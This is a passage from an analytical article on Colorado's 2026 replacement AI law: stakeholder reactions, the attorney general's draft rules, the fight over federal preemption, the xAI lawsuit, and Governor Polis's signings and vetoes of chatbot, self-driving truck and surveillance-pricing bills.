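Lawmakers also removed the duty of reasonable care and the whole concept of algorithmic discrimination, neither of which was on the letter's list. This resolved Polis's complaint that the 2024 act punished unintended results. The new law has no discrimination standard of its own and leaves the question of intent to the state's existing civil rights law.

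### What the two sides made of it

Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association called the law "a more balanced path forward". Furman especially liked how the work group had assigned liability and its refusal to let individuals sue under the law. A coalition of labour and consumer groups also welcomed the law as "a good first step" because it offers a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination.

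The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington, was much more critical. It listed the safeguards that lawmakers had removed, starting with the duty of care, and objected that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough", according to KUNC.

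The firm Goodwin partly answers EPIC by arguing that companies may test their tools anyway to show that they took care, since they can no longer sign away their liability for discrimination. Some probably will, especially large vendors with many customers. But the incentive depends on the risk of a lawsuit, and a rejected applicant who sees only her own result will seldom have enough evidence to bring one.

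Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time with the first (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). He said that "everybody lost and everybody won" with the second, and that it offered less consumer protection than he would have liked.

### The attorney general's rules

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October. The office promised to consider comments received up to that day, so companies will have less than ten weeks between the final rules and the start of the law. The office does not seem to have published final rules by late November.

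The October draft would help the rejected applicant in several ways. For example, if a recruiter looked at her score of 58 and then rejected her, the draft presumes that the score influenced the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that a recruiter might have reached the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and it can find out what the recruiter did far more easily than the applicant can.

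The draft would also let her see the score, which the Chamber fears could help people reverse-engineer a vendor's model. It would require employers to name the sources of their data, including specific data brokers, and would presume that they know where their vendors got it. The Chamber has a point here, because the statute requires this information only to the extent that the developer has passed it on.

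Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked at the hearing for more time to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that such a statement is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months. The offer is even weaker because Weiser's term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, so a successor will make almost all of the enforcement decisions.

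Consumer advocates at the same hearing wanted stricter rules. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

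## Polis on federal rules and the limits of state regulation

While Weiser's office writes Colorado's rules, Polis has argued since 2024 that Congress should regulate AI. In his signing letter he warned that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and "deter competition", according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*. Four weeks later, in the joint letter with Weiser and Rodriguez, he presented the law as a signal to Washington that states wanted a national framework. This was an odd defence of a law he had just signed, because it amounted to asking Congress to override it. The three also said they were open to delaying the law so that Colorado could align with other states.

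### Why he wants Congress to act

Separate state laws cost more than one national law because companies may have to do similar work several times. First-year compliance would cost about $29,000 to $40,000 per business, according to the California estimate described earlier. A company subject to ten identical laws would pay that once. If the laws differed so much that no work for one counted toward another, the company would pay $290,000 to $400,000. The real cost would fall in between, since companies can reuse some of the work, as Colorado's 2024 act allowed.

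This argument is strongest for small developers that sell across the country. It also explains the worry about competition, because large companies can absorb such costs more easily. It is weak for the Denver employer that hires only in Colorado and so has only one state's law to follow.

Polis also thinks Colorado is too small to lead on tech regulation. In May 2026, after signing the new law, he told business leaders that "Colorado is a state, and we don't set national policies". He added that "a small to mid-sized state" could cut itself off from opportunity by asserting itself, according to Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations*. A company that dislikes a state's rules can more easily leave Colorado, a market of about six million people, than California, which has more than six times as many.

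Rodriguez, unlike Polis, sees inaction in Congress as a reason for states to regulate AI. "We can't just sit around and wait for the feds to do nothing", he told Colorado Politics, adding that states have always had to take the lead. Other states have not followed Colorado very closely. Texas softened its AI law to require intent for discrimination claims, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill as "burdensome", and Connecticut passed a law that focuses on employment decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). An employer that hires nationwide now faces a patchwork of state laws much like the one Polis predicted.

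### The moratorium and the split with Weiser

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. Polis backed the moratorium, but his office would have preferred a shorter one, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*. His office told the Reason Foundation that he supported "pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could work out "a true 50-state solution".

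That position combines two different policies. Congress can replace state law with a national standard, or it can forbid states to regulate without setting one. If a federal law gave the rejected job applicant notice, an explanation and a human review, it would replace her rights under Colorado law with similar ones. The House moratorium would have removed Colorado's protections without replacing them. Title VII would still have prohibited discrimination, but nobody would have had to tell her that software had scored her.

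Polis wanted the moratorium to give Congress time to pass a federal standard, but Congress had already had time to act. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, and none passed. By late September 2025 they had introduced more than 120 in the next one, all still pending, according to Brennan Center for Justice counts that Colorado Politics cites. A moratorium might also have made a federal standard less likely, because companies that had already escaped state regulation would have had less reason to bargain over a federal law. It would also have blocked Colorado's law, which the joint letter had presented as a way to get Congress's attention.

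Weiser had also signed that letter and wanted a federal law, but on 16 May 2025 he and the attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led a bipartisan group of 40 in opposing the moratorium. He called it "a huge mistake" to ban state action just as people were beginning to understand AI's benefits and harms, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025). Titone called the ten-year ban "crazy" and said states had to be "the laboratories of democracy".

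Weiser later said in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that he would accept preemption only if the federal law contained clear and enforceable protections and let state attorneys general enforce it. Until Congress passed such a law, he wrote, the answer to a bad state law was to improve it, "not to block all states from adopting any forms of consumer protection". Weiser has an institutional interest in keeping enforcement powers for offices like his, but his conditions are still more protective than Polis's position because he would give up state law only after Congress had replaced it.

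Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to include the moratorium in the Senate's version of the budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99-1. An attempt to put AI provisions into the annual defence bill also failed in December 2025. EPIC later criticised Polis for supporting a ten-year ban despite bipartisan opposition. EPIC did not mention that he preferred a shorter ban, though the House had passed a ten-year one.

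### Trump's order

After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025 created a legal task force to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that did not comply. It singled out Colorado, claiming that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". It also criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", an argument close to Polis's own.

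Polis replied by calling on Congress to pass a national law with "important consumer protections". "The longer Congress dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see", he told Colorado Politics. Rodriguez said that having the president mention his bill was "a feather in my cap, I guess". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that only Congress, not an executive order, could preempt state law. Weiser called the threat to withhold money unlawful and unconstitutional and promised to go to court.

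Polis also said he was encouraged by the work group, which was seeking a bill that would suit Colorado and avoid losing broadband money. The federal threat therefore gave him another reason to replace the 2024 act, although he had convened the group two months before the order. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that he told the outlet much the same, and that he had "initially" supported a moratorium and still backed a national framework. He did not renew his call for a temporary ban in the quoted parts of either statement.

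### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. It claimed that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied people equal protection of the laws. On free speech, xAI argued that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The act's discrimination duties mostly concerned uses such as scoring loan applications, which that argument fits less well than it fits a chatbot's answers about racial justice.

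The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's lawsuit on 24 April, arguing only that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the government says the act "compels discrimination" by holding companies responsible for unintended disparate impact, and "authorizes discrimination" by exempting some uses of AI that promote diversity.

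The hiring tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women shows what the government means by compulsion. The employer could raise the number of women to 40 by lowering the pass mark only for women, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. But it could also keep one pass mark for everyone and stop the tool from marking down gaps in employment, if those gaps don't predict performance. The act required reasonable care and set no ratio for companies to reach. The government's argument would also threaten Title VII's disparate-impact rule, which puts employers under the same pressure.

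The exemption covered AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department described it as a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms", which makes it sound broader than it was, since it applied to whom a company invites to apply, not whom it hires. The objection still has some substance, because an employer might have relied on the exemption to show a job advertisement only to members of one race.

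Like the Justice Department, Polis disliked liability without intent, but he asked legislators to reconsider it as a matter of policy, while the department argues that the Constitution forbids them to impose it. If the department is right, Congress might not be able to cover unintended discrimination either, even in the national law Polis wants. Polis also complained about paperwork and harm to industry, which are not part of the department's claim. His worry about a patchwork of state laws is closest to xAI's argument about regulating companies in other states.

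It isn't clear what Polis thought of the lawsuit, in which Weiser was the defendant. He carried on with the replacement bill and signed it 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case. EPIC notes that the 2026 law removes many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

### How long the pause lasts

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause in enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the order covers the 2024 act and any law passed in the 2026 session to replace it, which appears to include SB 26-189.

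Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. If Weiser's office adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and the judge will need time to decide. A company that breaks the new law in January may therefore never be penalised for it.

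Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting only xAI. The order's wording has no such limit, and Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also treats it as a general pause. Companies must still comply from 1 January, but the pause may give them some of the extra time business groups requested in October. As of mid-November, the case was still open, with no ruling on the merits.

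The Trump administration has turned against the 2026 replacement act as well. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law might displace the act. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC's theory is that the act's liability provisions put "pressure" on developers to alter their models' outputs, which could violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. But those provisions mainly apply Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated tools, so it's hard to see why the theory would apply only to AI laws. If the FTC succeeded, Polis would get preemption without the national consumer protections he had asked for.

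### What he signed and vetoed in 2026

In his May 2026 remarks, Polis said Colorado could adopt rules that "California, Texas, or New York have adopted" but should be "very thoughtful and careful" about writing its own. The law he had just signed only partly meets that test. It and California's rules on automated decisions both start on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different", and Colorado left out California's right to opt out.

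He departed further from the test on 29 May, when he signed HB 26-1263, a safety law for chatbots. From January 2027, operators must estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). For minors, operators must also take measures against sexually explicit content and emotional dependence, and may not reward them for using the service more. Operators may not present a chatbot to any user as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer.

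Supporters called the chatbot law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). If they are right, Colorado went beyond the big states that Polis had suggested following. Some bereaved parents thought the law was too weak. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, asked Polis to veto it because companies would only have to do what was "technically feasible", according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Lori and Avery Schott, who also lost a daughter, said the law would give parents a "false sense of safety" and shield technology companies from liability.

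The day before, Polis had vetoed HB 26-1286, which would have required a licensed commercial driver in every large self-driving truck. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), the driver would have had to monitor the vehicle and intervene if necessary, and violations would have carried a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $2,000 for a second. The bill had passed with wide bipartisan support. When Polis vetoed a similar bill in 2025, he objected that "No other state has such a mandate", according to Truck Driver News. The 2026 veto therefore fits his stated principle well.

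His safety argument is weaker. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Polis said the bill would keep Colorado from using technology that could make roads safer, and that he blamed most crashes on human error. Human error is a reason to let software drive, but the bill would have allowed that as long as a person was there to take over. Requiring that person would have removed much of the saving on drivers' wages, which may be why companies would have stayed away. The state transport department and the State Patrol testified against the bill, but both belong to the executive branch that Polis heads.

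On 2 June Polis vetoed HB 26-1210, which would have banned companies from using personal data, such as a shopper's browsing history, to set individual prices and wages. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) quotes his objection that the bill "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". Lawmakers had exempted loyalty and discount programmes, but Polis said companies could still get into trouble over a harmless discount that the definitions missed. EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) disputes this, pointing to a long list of exempted discounts.

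Polis said it made sense to target unfairly high prices instead, but the difference between a discount and a surcharge can depend on the list price. Suppose a shop lists diapers at $20 and its software sends a $4 coupon to everyone except parents who urgently need them. Those parents pay $20 and everyone else pays $16. The result is the same if the shop lists the diapers at $16 and charges those parents $4 more. A ban on surcharges alone would stop the second scheme and allow the first. Maryland's 2026 law covers only grocery prices, and only where shoppers end up paying more. It is closer to what Polis wanted and may have this weakness.

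Polis also called HB 26-1210 redundant because he had just signed the AI law, SB 26-189, according to KUNC's *Polis vetoes “surveillance pricing,” arbitration and plastic waste reduction bills* (2026). He was wrong about most retail prices, such as the price of diapers, which fall outside the fields SB 26-189 covers. SB 26-189 may cover some decisions about pay, but it would give workers information and a chance to challenge the decision, while HB 26-1210 would have banned the practice.

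Senator Iman Jodeh, a sponsor of both the pricing bill and the chatbot law, called the veto "a missed opportunity". Her co-sponsor Mabrey said that nearly 80% of Coloradans supported a ban and that Polis had ignored them, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026). Support for the bill's aim doesn't resolve Polis's complaint about its wording, but his own suggestion would have left a large gap. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which had hosted his May remarks, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put common discounts at legal risk.

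Polis vetoed 12 bills after the 2026 session, a record for him, and at least five of the vetoes favoured the technology industry, according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026). Besides the truck and pricing bills, he rejected a 24-hour deadline for social media companies to answer search warrants, a 5% fee on purchases inside video games and a limit on credit card fees. His reported reasons mostly concern the bills themselves, such as free speech in the social media case, rather than the lack of a national standard. Democratic lawmakers have promised to revive some of the vetoed ideas in 2027, when Colorado will have a new governor.
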